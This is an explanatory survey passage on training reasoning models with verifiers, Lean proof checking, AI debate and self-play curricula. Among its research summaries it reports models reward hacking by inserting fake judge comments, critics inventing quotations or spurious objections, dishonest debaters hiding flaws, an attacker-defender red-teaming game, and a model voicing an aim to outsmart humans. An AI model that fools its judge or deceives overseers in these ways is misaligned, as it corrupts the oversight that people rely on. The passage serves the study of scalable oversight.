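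Liu and colleagues call the second model a discriminator, but it is partly a verifier. It first learns from judgements by OpenAI's o4-mini. During joint training, it is rewarded for telling the reasoner's slices from slices of reference solutions, as in a GAN. It is also rewarded for calling slices sound when the solution's final answer is correct and unsound when it is wrong. The second signal is noisy, because a wrong solution usually contains some sound steps.

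The table shows the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter reasoner on AIME 2024, with a discriminator of 1.5 billion parameters.

| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 54.0% |
| Reward for the final answer only | 56.3% |
| With an ordinary frozen critic | 56.7% |
| With a frozen critic that had learned to judge slices | 58.6% |
| With the same critic, trained alongside the reasoner | 61.3% |

Ordinary reinforcement learning accounts for 2.3 points of the total 7.3-point gain, the frozen slice critic for another 2.3 and joint training for the remaining 2.7. The test has only 30 problems, so 2.7 points is less than one problem. But Liu and colleagues averaged the results over three training runs with ten evaluations each, so the benefit of joint training looks real, though modest.

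They also trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with a discriminator of the same size, because no smaller Llama reasoning model was available. The reasoner's accuracy rose from 43.7 to 53.7 per cent. A critic of equal size can evidently help a reasoner become more accurate, at least while training keeps correcting both models against known answers. This is consistent with the failure in the school-mathematics game, where a verifier the same size as the prover also left the prover accurate but did not make its solutions easy to check.

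Liu and colleagues then removed the reward for the final answer and had the discriminator judge only the first three slices. Accuracy was 57.7 per cent, slightly above the 56.3 per cent achieved by rewarding the answer, and training took 6 hours instead of 16. This suggests that the method could extend to proofs, which have no final answer, though they did not test it on proofs. The discriminator would then depend on its earlier training and on the reference solutions, and a proof can resemble a good solution without being sound. In another experiment, they used a discriminator to train the reasoner to imitate the style of Google's Gemini. Experts' success in telling the two apart fell from 82.3 to 55.9 per cent. The reasoner never saw Gemini's text, and the training did not consider whether its steps were right.

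### Checkers that do not learn

A formal proof checker avoids the problem of a verifier that can be persuaded. The best known is Lean, a programming language and proof assistant from 2013. A mathematician or a model writes the theorem and its proof as code, and a small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the definitions and from results already proved. Other programs can check an exported proof independently (de Moura, *Lean*, 2026). *From Trust to Verification* (Simons Foundation, 2026) explains that mathematicians have long needed this kind of checking because none of them can personally check every result their work relies on.

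Lean's kernel has no parameters to train, and fluent writing does not affect whether a proof passes. Optimising the prover further does not change what counts as a valid step, so soundness holds against every prover, barring a bug in the kernel. Training can make a learned verifier harder to fool but cannot guarantee soundness. Lean can serve the same role in training as the rules do in Go, giving a reward of 1 for each proof that passes, for as many attempts as the computing budget allows.

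Formal checking is less complete, because a correct proof in ordinary language earns no reward until someone translates every step, including those a mathematician would call obvious. A learned verifier can read the original, give half marks for a sound idea with a gap, and explain where the gap is. Formal systems still kept pace in 2025. Shao and colleagues note that Seed-Prover, which writes formal proofs, also solved five of the six problems at that year's IMO.

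Some systems combine a model with an exact check in other ways. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes "self-proving models", in which a fixed, hand-written verifier sends queries to a trained prover about each answer. In Zou, Zhao and colleagues' *BiVerify* (2026), a model checks finished solutions using programs for the exact calculations, but the model still decides whether each solution is correct. The programs reduce its errors, but it can still misinterpret a result and accept a wrong solution.

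Lean checks the theorem as written in code, so it will accept a valid proof of the wrong statement. Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026) describes AxiomProver, a system that translates a problem from ordinary language into Lean, proves it, and passes every step to a separate checker. The checker verifies the proof but not the translation. A prover rewarded for passing could therefore exploit a faulty translation, much as an incorrect program can pass a weak set of tests.

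By late 2026, models had gone far beyond the competition results of 2025. In July 2025, one of OpenAI's models scored 35 out of 42 at the IMO, according to OpenAI's *First Proof submissions*. In August 2026, its Astra model solved ten open research problems, each with a Lean proof, for about $2,000 of computation in total, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says its next model, Astra, has solved ten open problems*. Two months later, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts along with *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. They contained results on 372 of the roughly 4,000 problems it had given to an internal model. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) put the share of the 372 problems solved in full at 63 per cent, and the computation per result at roughly three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro use.

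Leech and colleagues counted complete Lean proofs for only 42 per cent of the results. Chen (2026) reported in *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors* that OpenAI's notes warned of possible errors in the rest. Within four days, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others. A mathematician who wants to rely on a result without a Lean proof still has to read it or trust another reader, and when hundreds of manuscripts arrive on one day, that reader will often be another model.

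## Does arguing against a copy of itself make a model's answers easier to judge?

A reader who cannot check a long proof may still be able to tell who is right when two models argue about it. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed training models this way on questions that are too hard for people to judge directly. Their proposal carries self-play from Go into language almost unchanged:

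1. Two copies of a model see the same question, and each states an answer.
2. The copies take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
3. A judge, who may know much less than they do, reads the exchange and decides which copy gave the most true and useful information.
4. The winner gains what the loser loses, and the model learns from the result.

The debate is needed only during training. Afterwards, the model can simply state its answer.

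Suppose two copies of a model, Alice and Bob, debate where someone should go on holiday. Alice says Alaska, and Bob says Bali, which is warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an express service takes only two weeks. A judge who stopped reading halfway might pick the wrong place, so the debate should continue until neither copy expects another statement to change the judge's mind.

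The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, honesty is the winning strategy, and two copies that have learned to play well will both tell the truth. But if judges find some lies more convincing than their refutations, the same training teaches the copies to lie more persuasively.

### One line through a large tree

A novice can't tell whether a move by AlphaGo Zero is good, but can count the score after another copy of the program replies and the two play to the end. The move's value depends on every possible continuation, and a single game is evidence about all of them because each side looked for the strongest reply. Irving and colleagues expected debate to work similarly, with arguments and counterarguments in place of moves. But a debate has no score to count, so it has to reach a statement that the judge can assess correctly.

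Complexity theory, which classifies problems by the computation they need, gives a precise version of this argument. It replaces the judge with a program that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. The problems such a program can solve alone form the class P. If a model supplies a solution and the program only has to check it, the class becomes NP, which includes sudoku puzzles of any size. If two models argue for a polynomial number of rounds and both play perfectly, the class becomes PSPACE, which contains every problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

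One such problem is counting the primes below a very large number. As a small example, suppose Alice claims there are seven primes below 16, when there are six. She must say how many lie in each half, and she answers four below 8 and three from 8 to 15. The second figure is wrong, so Bob picks that half. Alice then claims one prime from 8 to 11 and two from 12 to 15, and Bob picks the second range. After two more rounds, Alice is left claiming that 15 is prime, and the judge only has to check that number. For a range of about a billion numbers, the same method takes 30 rounds.

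Bob wins because he always knows which half contains the error. The theorem allows the debaters unlimited computing power, which real models don't have.

### An experiment with hidden digits

Language models in 2018 were too weak to debate, so Irving and colleagues tested the idea with pictures of handwritten digits. They trained a small image classifier, the judge, to recognise a digit from a few randomly chosen non-black pixels. It was right 59.4 per cent of the time with six pixels and 48.2 per cent with four.

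In the debate, two players saw the whole picture. One argued for the true digit and the other for a false one. They announced their digits, then took turns revealing one pixel each, and the judge decided which digit fitted the pixels better. The liar won if any of the nine wrong digits would have succeeded. The honest player still won on 88.9 per cent of the pictures with six pixels revealed and 85.2 per cent with four. When the liar did not have to name a digit in advance, these figures fell to 74.4 and 59.7 per cent, because the liar could adapt its answer to the pixels already revealed.

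The players were not trained. They chose their pixels by tree search with full access to the judge, so the experiment shows that honesty was the better strategy in this game but doesn't test whether training would find it. The players also couldn't lie about a pixel, which gave the judge some reliable evidence. In most of the successful lies, the liar claimed that the digit was an 8 or a 9. The rules let players reveal only pixels that were not black, so an honest player couldn't refute an 8 by revealing a black pixel where an 8 would be white.

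### Running debates without training

Once language models could argue, researchers first prompted existing models to debate. These studies measure whether a debate helps a judge, but they do not show what models would learn if they were rewarded for winning.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used questions about science-fiction stories with a median length of about 7,000 tokens. Each question had a right answer and a tempting wrong one. The debaters could read the story, but the judge saw only their arguments and quotations, and a program marked each quotation that matched the text. For comparison, a single persuader argued for one answer, which was right half of the time, while the judge asked it questions.

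| Judge | No help | Single persuader | Debate | Judge reads the story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% | 93% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% | not tested |

Khan and colleagues then made the debaters more persuasive by generating several arguments and keeping the one that another model rated most convincing. The judge became more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive, but less accurate when a model arguing alone was more persuasive. This supports the claim that lying is harder, at least where quotations can expose a lie. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that without verified quotations, a debater could invent a different story in which its answer was right.

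Debate helps less when the judge can see everything the debaters see. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, ran debates on nine tasks, including mathematics, logic and science questions. Debate beat a single persuader on every task, but it clearly beat the judge's unaided answers only on tasks where a text was hidden from the judge. On those tasks, the judge did better still when it could read the text itself. On the other tasks, judges somewhat weaker than the debaters gained little or nothing from debate. Reducing the debate from three rounds to one made no significant difference.

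Kenton and colleagues also looked at cases where a model argued for the answer it had chosen itself. When the model argued alone, it convinced the judge about as often when its answer was wrong as when it was right, so rewarding it for convincing the judge would have reinforced its mistakes. When an opponent argued against it, the judge rejected wrong answers much more often, but also rejected more of the right ones.

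In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) examined when debate helps a judge that can see everything. Their debaters wrote programs or solved visual puzzles, and a critic could agree or disagree with the answer. They scored the judge on how well it recognised both right and wrong answers. In three of five pairings of debater and judge, debate raised this score by 14 to 16 points over a lone persuader, mainly because the judge accepted fewer wrong answers. In the other two, debate made no measurable difference. There, the critic was no better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge tended to repeat the critic's view instead of checking it. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern is plausible because a critic that knows no more than the judge has little to add.

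Judges may also start with a mistaken belief. In Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, about half of the judges started with a false idea about a scientific or technical subject, such as that supersonic passenger aircraft never existed. Reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised people's accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. With a single persuader, accuracy barely changed, going from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent. Most training would have to use model judges, because people cannot read millions of debates, and the results for model judges were mixed. In one test, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85 to 90 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85 to 79 per cent, a drop that may be due to chance.

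### Training the debaters

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the same kind of hidden-story questions. The model first imitated transcripts of earlier debates, then learned from debates against itself. At each turn, it wrote two alternative speeches, and the program continued the debate from each to the end. The judge, a version of GPT-4-Turbo trained on human verdicts, then gave its confidence in each side.

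Training used a variant of DPO, which normally records only which of two outputs is better. Arnesen and colleagues also used the size of the difference. If $r_0$ and $r_1$ are the judge's average confidence in the speaker's answer after each speech, the model learns to prefer the first speech with probability

$$P = \sigma\big(7\,(r_0 - r_1)\big)$$

If one speech leads to a confidence of 0.8 and the other to 0.6, $P$ is 0.80. If they lead to 0.8 and 0.79, $P$ is only 0.52, so the model learns little from the pair.

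The trained debater won 67 per cent of its debates against versions from other stages of training, up from 31 per cent. The judge's accuracy rose by 4 points, even though no reward depended on which answer was right. A model trained to persuade the judge without an opponent also became more convincing, but it did not make the judge more accurate.

After training, the debater quoted almost twice as much from the story as before, while the persuader quoted less and repeated itself. The debater's skill also carried over to another judge, GPT-4o, far better than the persuader's. Training against an opponent apparently discourages arguments that work only on one judge.

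To find out which part of a debate helps, Arnesen and colleagues gave the judge different combinations of speeches and averaged its accuracy over all stages of training:

| What the judge read | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| A single persuader | 68% |
| Two opposing persuaders, in separate readings | 72% |
| Two opposing persuaders, side by side | 75% |
| A debate | 77% |

Most of the 9-point gain came from seeing a case for each answer. Letting the debaters reply to each other added only 2 points, and one-round debates worked as well as two-round debates. Elasky and colleagues likewise found that rebuttals added nothing to a critic's first statement. These results fit poorly with the original theory, in which debate is powerful because it follows one disputed point through many rounds.

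### Keeping a judge from being fooled

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested debate as a remedy for reward hacking. They used competition mathematics to train a model roughly as strong as Gemini 2.5 Flash, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. In the debate version, one model both wrote the solutions and criticised them. The judge read each solution with its critique and voted eight times. If six votes favoured the solution, the model received a reward of 0.75 as generator and 0.25 as critic. The researchers used the known answers only to measure the results.

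Without a critic, the generator learned to fool the judge by inserting comments that looked like the judge's own remarks. These appeared in about 90 per cent of its solutions by the time training was 30 per cent complete. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. The reward kept rising while the share of correct solutions fell.

With the critic, the judge's verdicts stayed accurate for much longer and the generator kept its gains. The generator's best accuracy on new problems was 74.7 per cent, against 72.6 without the critic and 77.3 for RLVR, which used the known answers. Avoiding a later decline matters more than the higher peak, because developers with no answer key can't see when accuracy has peaked and so wouldn't know when to stop training.

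The critic had to train alongside the generator, since early tests with a fixed critic did no better than tests without one. Without a word limit, its critiques kept getting longer and it won on almost every problem, because the judge was biased towards long texts. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this but leave little room to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues expect debate training to end with the judge being fooled unless developers add a restriction like this. A similar experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026) did raise accuracy, but its critic learned to win with spurious objections.

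The critic's reward affected its behavior more than its instructions did. Kenton and colleagues told it to confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often did, but by the end it rarely did so. When they weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its verdicts to 50 words, the critic began to invent quotations from the solution. Letting the generator reply made the weakened judge more accurate, so a second exchange can help when the judge cannot work out the answer alone.

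In a separate test, the critic was rewarded for convincing the judge of the true verdict, whichever side it favoured. The critic improved only slowly, although it could learn to recognise wrong solutions well when that was its whole task. This suggests that, at least with this judge, recognising a wrong solution was easier than convincing the judge of the true verdict. Mathematics may be a favourable case, because the judge can redo some of the calculations, which it can't do for questions of taste or policy.

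### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

A more basic objection came from debates between people. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reported on trials in which people debated physics problems. The researchers found ways to counter several dishonest tactics. For example, if a debater made a vague statement and later changed its meaning, the opponent could question a saved copy of the debater that didn't know how the debate had continued. But the researchers found no way to counter what they called obfuscated arguments.

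Such an argument has many steps, nearly all of them sound, and neither side knows where the error is. Take RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two primes. A standard test quickly shows that it has factors without revealing what they are. A dishonest debater can still argue that it has none, by picking some number $X$ and making two claims:

- The number has no factor below $X$.
- The number has no factor above $X$.

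The honest debater knows that at least one claim is false, but reliably choosing a false one at every split would amount to finding the factors, which nobody can do for a number of this size. If the honest debater guesses, the debate will almost certainly end at a small range that contains no factor, and the dishonest debater will win. In the example with primes below 16, Bob could find the error because he could count the primes himself.

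A judge who distrusts every long argument whose steps nobody can fully check may also reject honest ones. Suppose a correct argument has 100 steps and a dishonest opponent says each has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong. If those chances were independent, the argument would have only a 37 per cent chance of being sound. The honest debater says the steps are reliable enough, but almost every step the judge inspects would be correct whichever debater is right.

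Barnes and Christiano conceded that a judge could learn to reject the factoring trick, since factoring is known to be hard. Their physics arguments were harder to dismiss. The honest ones were also long, taking about 30 claims to lay out less than half of the argument, and the judge often had to be 99 per cent sure of a single claim to side with the honest debater. They concluded that debate can be trusted only when an argument is short enough that a random search would find an error, or robust enough to survive a few errors.

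In principle, the model can avoid the problem by writing out its whole argument, which leaves nothing hidden. But *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that an argument with steps simple enough for a person to follow can be too long for the model to write, even when the model's own calculation is short.

### Estimating instead of choosing

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changed the rules so that the honest side no longer has to locate the error. One model, the prover, breaks its argument into smaller claims, and the other, the estimator, gives the probability that each is true. The prover then picks a claim, says whether its probability is too high or too low, and breaks that claim down in turn. This repeats until the claims are simple enough for a person to judge. In each round, the prover gains in proportion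 to the estimator's error if the prover named the right direction, and loses if it named the wrong one.

Suppose one of the ten parts of the prover's argument is false and neither model can identify it. The estimator can give each part a 90 per cent probability of being true and the whole argument a probability of zero. The prover will probably pick a true part, where the estimate is off by only 0.1. If it hides a flaw this way again, the next error is about 0.01, so hiding the flaw gains the prover very little. By contrast, if a dishonest estimator gives low probabilities to true claims, an honest prover can pick one that it can identify as true and win when a person confirms it.

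Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an estimator can compete with any dishonest prover using only moderately more computation than the prover, as long as each claim splits into a small, fixed number of parts. The computation needed rises exponentially with that number. An honest prover is sure to win only if it can answer every smaller question it raises and its argument is stable. Stability means that if each smaller claim has at most a probability $\epsilon$ of being wrong, the conclusion changes with a probability of at most $\rho\epsilon$, where $\rho$ is a modest constant. An early version of the paper defined stability in a way that made the main theorem wrong, and three researchers who later joined as authors corrected the error.

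An argument that weighs many pieces of evidence can be stable. If two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, a majority will still support that conclusion after a few turn out to be flawed. Here $\rho$ is 4, compared with 10 for a chain of ten steps that must all be right. The theorem guarantees an honest prover an average reward of only $1/\rho^{d+1}$, where $d$ is the number of times the debate breaks a claim down. With $d = 3$, that is 1/256 for the drug evidence and 1/10,000 for the chain, although the reward for a single round can be as high as 1. If every way of arguing for a true conclusion is unstable, the prover loses, because the estimator can't tell its argument from an obfuscated one. This puts mathematical proofs at a disadvantage, since one false step can invalidate them.

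## Can a model learn from opponents and problems it makes for itself?

In the debate experiments, people supplied the questions. A model that set its own would never run out of them and could make them harder as it improved. This requires two models, a proposer that sets problems and a solver that tries to solve them. If the proposer earned a reward whenever the solver failed, it would learn to set impossible problems.

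### Tasks just out of reach

Sukhbaatar, Lin and colleagues (2017), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Automatic Curricula via Asymmetric Self-Play*, avoided impossible problems by making the proposer carry out each task before setting it. Two policies, called Alice and Bob, take turns controlling the same agent in a simulated world. In a maze, for example, Alice might turn on a light, open a door and then stop. The program resets the maze, and Bob has to bring it into the same state. In another version there is no reset, and Bob has to undo what Alice did. If Alice takes $t_A$ steps and Bob takes $t_B$, their rewards are

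$$R_A = \gamma\max(0,\ t_B - t_A), \qquad R_B = -\gamma\, t_B$$

where $\gamma$ is a scaling constant. If Bob fails, $t_B$ is all the time that Alice left him.

Suppose $\gamma$ is 1 and Alice and Bob share 30 steps. If Alice takes 5 steps and Bob also takes 5, she earns nothing. If he takes 12, she earns 7. If he fails, $t_B$ is 25 and she earns 20. But if she takes 12 steps to set a task that he fails, $t_B$ is only 18 and she earns 6. Alice therefore does best by finding the simplest task that Bob can't do, which is usually only slightly harder than the ones he can do.

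Sukhbaatar and colleagues argue that, in a world with finitely many states and no randomness, Bob takes the fastest route between any two states once he and Alice reach equilibrium. If he were slow on some task, Alice could gain reward by setting it and doing it the fastest way, and Bob could then improve.

In a corridor with 25 positions, Alice's tasks grew longer as Bob got better. When Alice moved at random instead, she helped Bob at first but later held him back, because she never set him a long walk. In the maze, practice with Alice helped Bob learn a separate task, reaching a flag, much sooner. The simulated world is the outside check, since it determines whether Bob has reached the required state.

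### Problems with answers from an interpreter

A language model can write a mathematics question without knowing whether it has an answer. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, got around this by having the model write small Python programs, whose outputs the Python interpreter can compute. One model plays both roles. As proposer, it usually writes a program and an input, and the interpreter runs them to get the output. As solver, the model then faces one of three tasks:

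- Predict the output from the program and the input.
- Find an input that makes the program produce a given output.
- Write a program that fits several inputs and outputs and a short description.

The system rejects programs that fail to run, use risky software packages or give different outputs on two runs. The interpreter also checks the solver's answers. The proposer's reward for a valid problem is $1-s$, where $s$ is the solver's success rate over several attempts. If $s$ is 0, the reward is also 0, which removes the incentive to set impossible problems.

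Training began with a single trivial program that returns its input. A 7-billion-parameter model already specialised in programming improved from 56.6 to 61.6 per cent on programming tests and from 23.9 to 39.1 per cent on mathematics tests, although it was trained only on its own programs. Its overall average of 50.4 was 1.8 points higher than that of the best comparable model trained on human-selected problems. The gain grew with model size, from 5.7 points at 3 billion parameters to 13.2 at 14 billion.

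Training the proposer contributed surprisingly little. The full method raised a general 7-billion-parameter model's overall average from 39.8 to 46.8, and training only the solver still raised it to 45.4. The variety of problems mattered more. The proposer's prompt normally includes some of its earlier problems and an instruction to write something different. Without those examples, the average was 43.8, and with output prediction as the only task, it was 43.3.

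### Problems with answers from a vote

*R-Zero* has no interpreter. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, trained a separate proposer and solver, both starting from the same model, on mathematics questions that the proposer wrote in ordinary language. The solver answers each question ten times, and its most common answer counts as correct. If $p$ is the share of answers that match it, the proposer's reward, before a penalty for repetition, is

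$$r = 1 - 2\left|p - \tfrac12\right|$$

The table compares this with *Absolute Zero*'s reward.

| Solver's success rate | Proposer's reward in *Absolute Zero* | Proposer's reward in *R-Zero* |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

*Absolute Zero* gives the highest reward to problems that the solver can only just solve, and *R-Zero* to those with a "success rate" of one half. In *R-Zero*, this rate is the share of the solver's answers that match its most common answer, whether or not that answer is right. It can't be 0, because at least one answer always matches the most common one. Suppose five of the ten answers are the same wrong number, three are right and two are something else. Then $p$ is 0.5, the proposer gets the maximum reward, and the solver learns to give the wrong number more often. If all ten answers are the same wrong number, the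 question counts as too easy.

The repetition penalty applies to questions with similar wording. If a group of them makes up 20 per cent of a batch, each loses 0.2 of its reward. The solver then trains only on questions where between three and seven of its ten answers agree. This filter also removes many questions that are too unclear to have a definite answer.

Over three rounds, the average score on seven mathematics tests rose from 42.6 to 49.9 for a 4-billion-parameter model and from 48.6 to 53.7 for an 8-billion-parameter model. With an untrained proposer, the averages were 45.0 and 52.1. Training the proposer accounted for about two thirds of the smaller model's gain but only about a third of the larger one's.

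A majority answer is usually more accurate than a single one, so a model can improve for a while by learning from it. But the vote becomes less reliable as the questions get harder. VentureBeat reported that 79 per cent of *R-Zero*'s labels were correct in the first round and 63 per cent by the third, judged against a stronger model. When Huang and colleagues continued training, the 4-billion-parameter model's average score peaked at 49.1 after the third round and fell to 46.5 after the fourth. A 0.6-billion-parameter model peaked after one round.

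### Games played in words

A game with fixed rules can be scored without an interpreter or a vote. Pengyu Cheng and colleagues trained a language model on one such game, Adversarial Taboo, in 2024. An attacker knows a secret word and steers a conversation so that the defender says it without realising. The attacker may not say the word. The defender wins by guessing the word, but loses if the guess is wrong. The model first imitated games played by GPT-4, then learned from games against itself. Its scores on several general reasoning tests also improved, even though the game contains no test questions.

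SPIRAL, which Bo Liu and colleagues introduced in 2025, trains a language model against itself on noughts and crosses, a negotiation game and a simplified form of poker. In the poker game, each of two players holds one of three cards and decides whether to bet. SPIRAL keeps a separate average reward for each role, because one role may have an advantage whoever plays it. Training on poker alone raised a 4-billion-parameter model's scores on mathematics and general reasoning by about 8 points, more than training it to imitate 25,000 expert games did.

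Poker probably improved the model's mathematics by rewarding habits that help with both, such as going through cases one by one and weighing outcomes by their probability, rather than by teaching it algebra. The model had already picked up these habits from human text but did not use them consistently. This would also explain why a model already trained to reason gained much less from SPIRAL.

### Attackers and defenders

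Practising on harmless puzzles does not make a model safe. Zhao and colleagues reported that a Llama model trained with *Absolute Zero* once wrote that its aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". A model needs a separate training signal for safety, and an opponent can help provide it.

Developers usually test a model with a fixed collection of harmful requests, train it to refuse them, and then look for new ones. In Self-RedTeam (2025), Mickel Liu and colleagues combined these steps into a game in which one model alternates between rewriting a request as the attacker and answering the rewritten version as the defender. A separate safety classifier decides whether the answer is harmful. Some requests are harmless, so the defender can't win by refusing everything.

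The attacker found a wider variety of attacks than one trained against a fixed defender, and the defender was safer than one trained against a fixed attacker. Liu and colleagues also show that if the two roles reach equilibrium, the defender gives a safe answer to every request. In practice, nobody can confirm that training has reached this point. KataGo was still open to further attacks after nine rounds of training against new adversaries, and Go has far fewer possible moves than language has sentences. The guarantee also covers only harm that the classifier can detect.

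### When the problems have no right answer

Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Survive or Collapse*, tried to find out why self-made training so often breaks down. They used a 4-billion-parameter model and a procedure similar to *Absolute Zero*'s, and varied three parts of it:

- **The filter.** It either admits only programs that run and give the same output twice, or admits every program in a readable format.
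- **The solver's reward.** The solver earns a reward either for giving the interpreter's output or for agreeing with its other answers. It answers each question 16 times, so an answer that appears 12 times earns 12/16 = 0.75.
- **The proposer's reward.** The proposer earns more when the solver fails. Failure means disagreeing either with the interpreter or with the output that the proposer itself claimed.

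They tested seven of the eight combinations on two tasks. In one, the solver predicts the output of Python programs. The other uses an artificial language with 15 operations, in which every valid program produces exactly one whole number.

| Filter | Solver rewarded for | Proposer's reference | Accuracy, Python | Accuracy, artificial language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | | | 14% | 53% |
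| On | True output | True output | 71% | 61% |
| On | Agreement | True output | 67% | 63% |
| On | Agreement | Own claim | 67% | 60% |
| Off | True output | True output | 0.2% | 50% |
| Off | True output | Own claim | 0.6% | 58% |
| Off | Agreement | True output | 0.2% | 38% |
| Off | Agreement | Own claim | 0.7% | 18% |

The solver learned Python well with the filter, even when its reward depended only on agreement. Every Python run without the filter collapsed, including those that rewarded the true output.

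The two kinds of reward failed in different ways. A solver rewarded for agreement can earn the maximum by always giving the same answer, even a wrong one. Within about 200 training steps, the solver's answers agreed almost perfectly and were almost all wrong. Every answer then earned the same reward, so there was no training signal to change the solver. When the solver was rewarded for matching the true output, the training problems filled up with programs that have no single true output. For example, Python may print the members of a set in a different order each time, so a solver that traces the program without error can still be marked wrong.

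Pu and colleagues conclude that filtering the training problems matters more than designing the reward. The Python results support this, but in the artificial language, where every problem has a definite answer, the reward also mattered. Without a filter, solvers rewarded for the true output stayed close to their starting accuracy, while those rewarded for agreement got much worse. The improvements on this task were also small, and with 150 test problems, each accuracy has a standard error of about 4 points.

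The filter also brings in outside information because it runs every program. Even when neither reward depended on the true outputs, the interpreter's results still determined what the solver practised on.

The oddest result is that training on Python collapsed sooner when the proposer's reward used the true outputs. This happened without the filter and with a solver rewarded for agreement. Pu and colleagues explain that a better-informed proposer writes clearer programs, on which the solver's answers most easily come to agree. But this may not be a general rule, because in the artificial language the solver with the better-informed proposer ended at 38 per cent instead of 18.

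They also let a fixed share of the faulty Python programs through the filter. With 5 per cent admitted, the gap between the solver's reward and its true accuracy during training rose from 0.16 to 0.44, but test accuracy was 66.8 per cent instead of 67.4. Test accuracy was still 65.1 per cent with 20 per cent admitted, but only 0.4 per cent with 40 per cent admitted. A developer who watched only the test scores would have had little warning of this collapse. In another run, the 5 per cent leak began after 150 steps of strict filtering, and accuracy ended at 48 per cent, compared with 69 per cent without a leak. The same leak had done almost no harm when present from the start, so either late leaks are worse or single runs vary a great deal.

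Strict filtering prevented collapse, but progress still stalled. Late in training, fewer than 1 per cent of the proposer's problems were both valid and suitably difficult, and the solver was mostly repeating old problems.

### When the problems are hard but useless

A problem can have a definite answer and a suitable difficulty and still teach the solver nothing useful. *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026), which adapts *R-Zero* to train a model that works with images and software tools, makes this objection to *R-Zero*'s reward. The reward measures how uncertain the solver is, not whether a problem would improve the solver's use of tools.

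Proposers also tend to settle on a few kinds of problem that reliably pay. *R-Zero*'s repetition penalty compares wording, so it misses the same problem in different words, and it looks at only one batch at a time. In *Preventing Curriculum Collapse in Self-Evolving Reasoning Systems*, Mishra (2026) sorts problems by meaning into 128 groups and multiplies the reward for suitable difficulty by

$$1 + 5\,e^{-n/\bar n}$$

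where $n$ measures how often the proposer has recently used that group and $\bar n$ is the average over all groups. The multiplier is 6 for an unused group, 2.8 for an average one and 1.2 for one used three times as often as average. The method beat *R-Zero* by about 4 points on each of two mathematics tests. The groups come from about 12,500 human-written problems, however, so this variety depends partly on human data.

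*Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (Jiang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) bases the proposer's reward on the structure of the problem instead of the solver's success rate. The proposer writes planning problems in words, together with a formal version and code to solve it. An optimisation program finds the exact answer to the formal version. Invalid problems get no reward. Valid ones get more if the code gives the right answer and the constraints affect each other, so the proposer can't raise its reward by adding duplicate constraints. This worked better than a reward based on success rates. However, the optimisation program uses only the formal version, so it can't check whether the description in words matches.

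### A third model that judges relevance

Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, trained for much longer than earlier projects to see where proposers end up. Their goal was to prove as many as possible of 3,323 theorems written for the proof checker Lean. Three copies of DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model with 7 billion parameters, take the roles of solver, proposer and guide. Each round works as follows:

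1. For every theorem that the solver has not yet proved, the proposer writes a related but simpler one.
2. The solver makes eight attempts at each original theorem and each new one, and Lean checks the proofs.
3. The guide, which does not learn during the run, rates each new theorem. It gives 0 to 5 points for relevance to the original, up to 2 for a simple conclusion and 1 for having no unnecessary assumptions. A very complicated conclusion brings the total to 0.
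4. The solver learns from its correct proofs of theorems that it proved in at most half of its attempts. The proposer's reward is the guide's rating times $1-s$, where $s$ is the solver's success rate. It is 0 if the solver never succeeded or if the theorem was among the easiest 30 per cent.

Suppose the solver proves a new theorem in two of eight attempts, so $1-s$ is 0.75. If the theorem is directly useful and cleanly stated, the guide might give it 4 + 2 + 1 = 7 points, and the proposer's reward is 5.25 before rescaling. An equally relevant theorem with a very complicated conclusion gets the proposer no reward.

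Without the guide, the proposer drifted towards theorems of the form "A or B or C". These rose to more than 80 per cent of its theorems, compared with less than 10 per cent of the original ones, and conclusions became nearly ten times as long. The proposer produced more theorems that the solver could learn from, but the solver proved fewer of the originals. Bailey and colleagues estimate from the shape of the curves that the solver would eventually prove 67.1 per cent of the originals with the guide and 65.5 per cent without it. The difference is small, and they advise caution about differences below 1.1 points.

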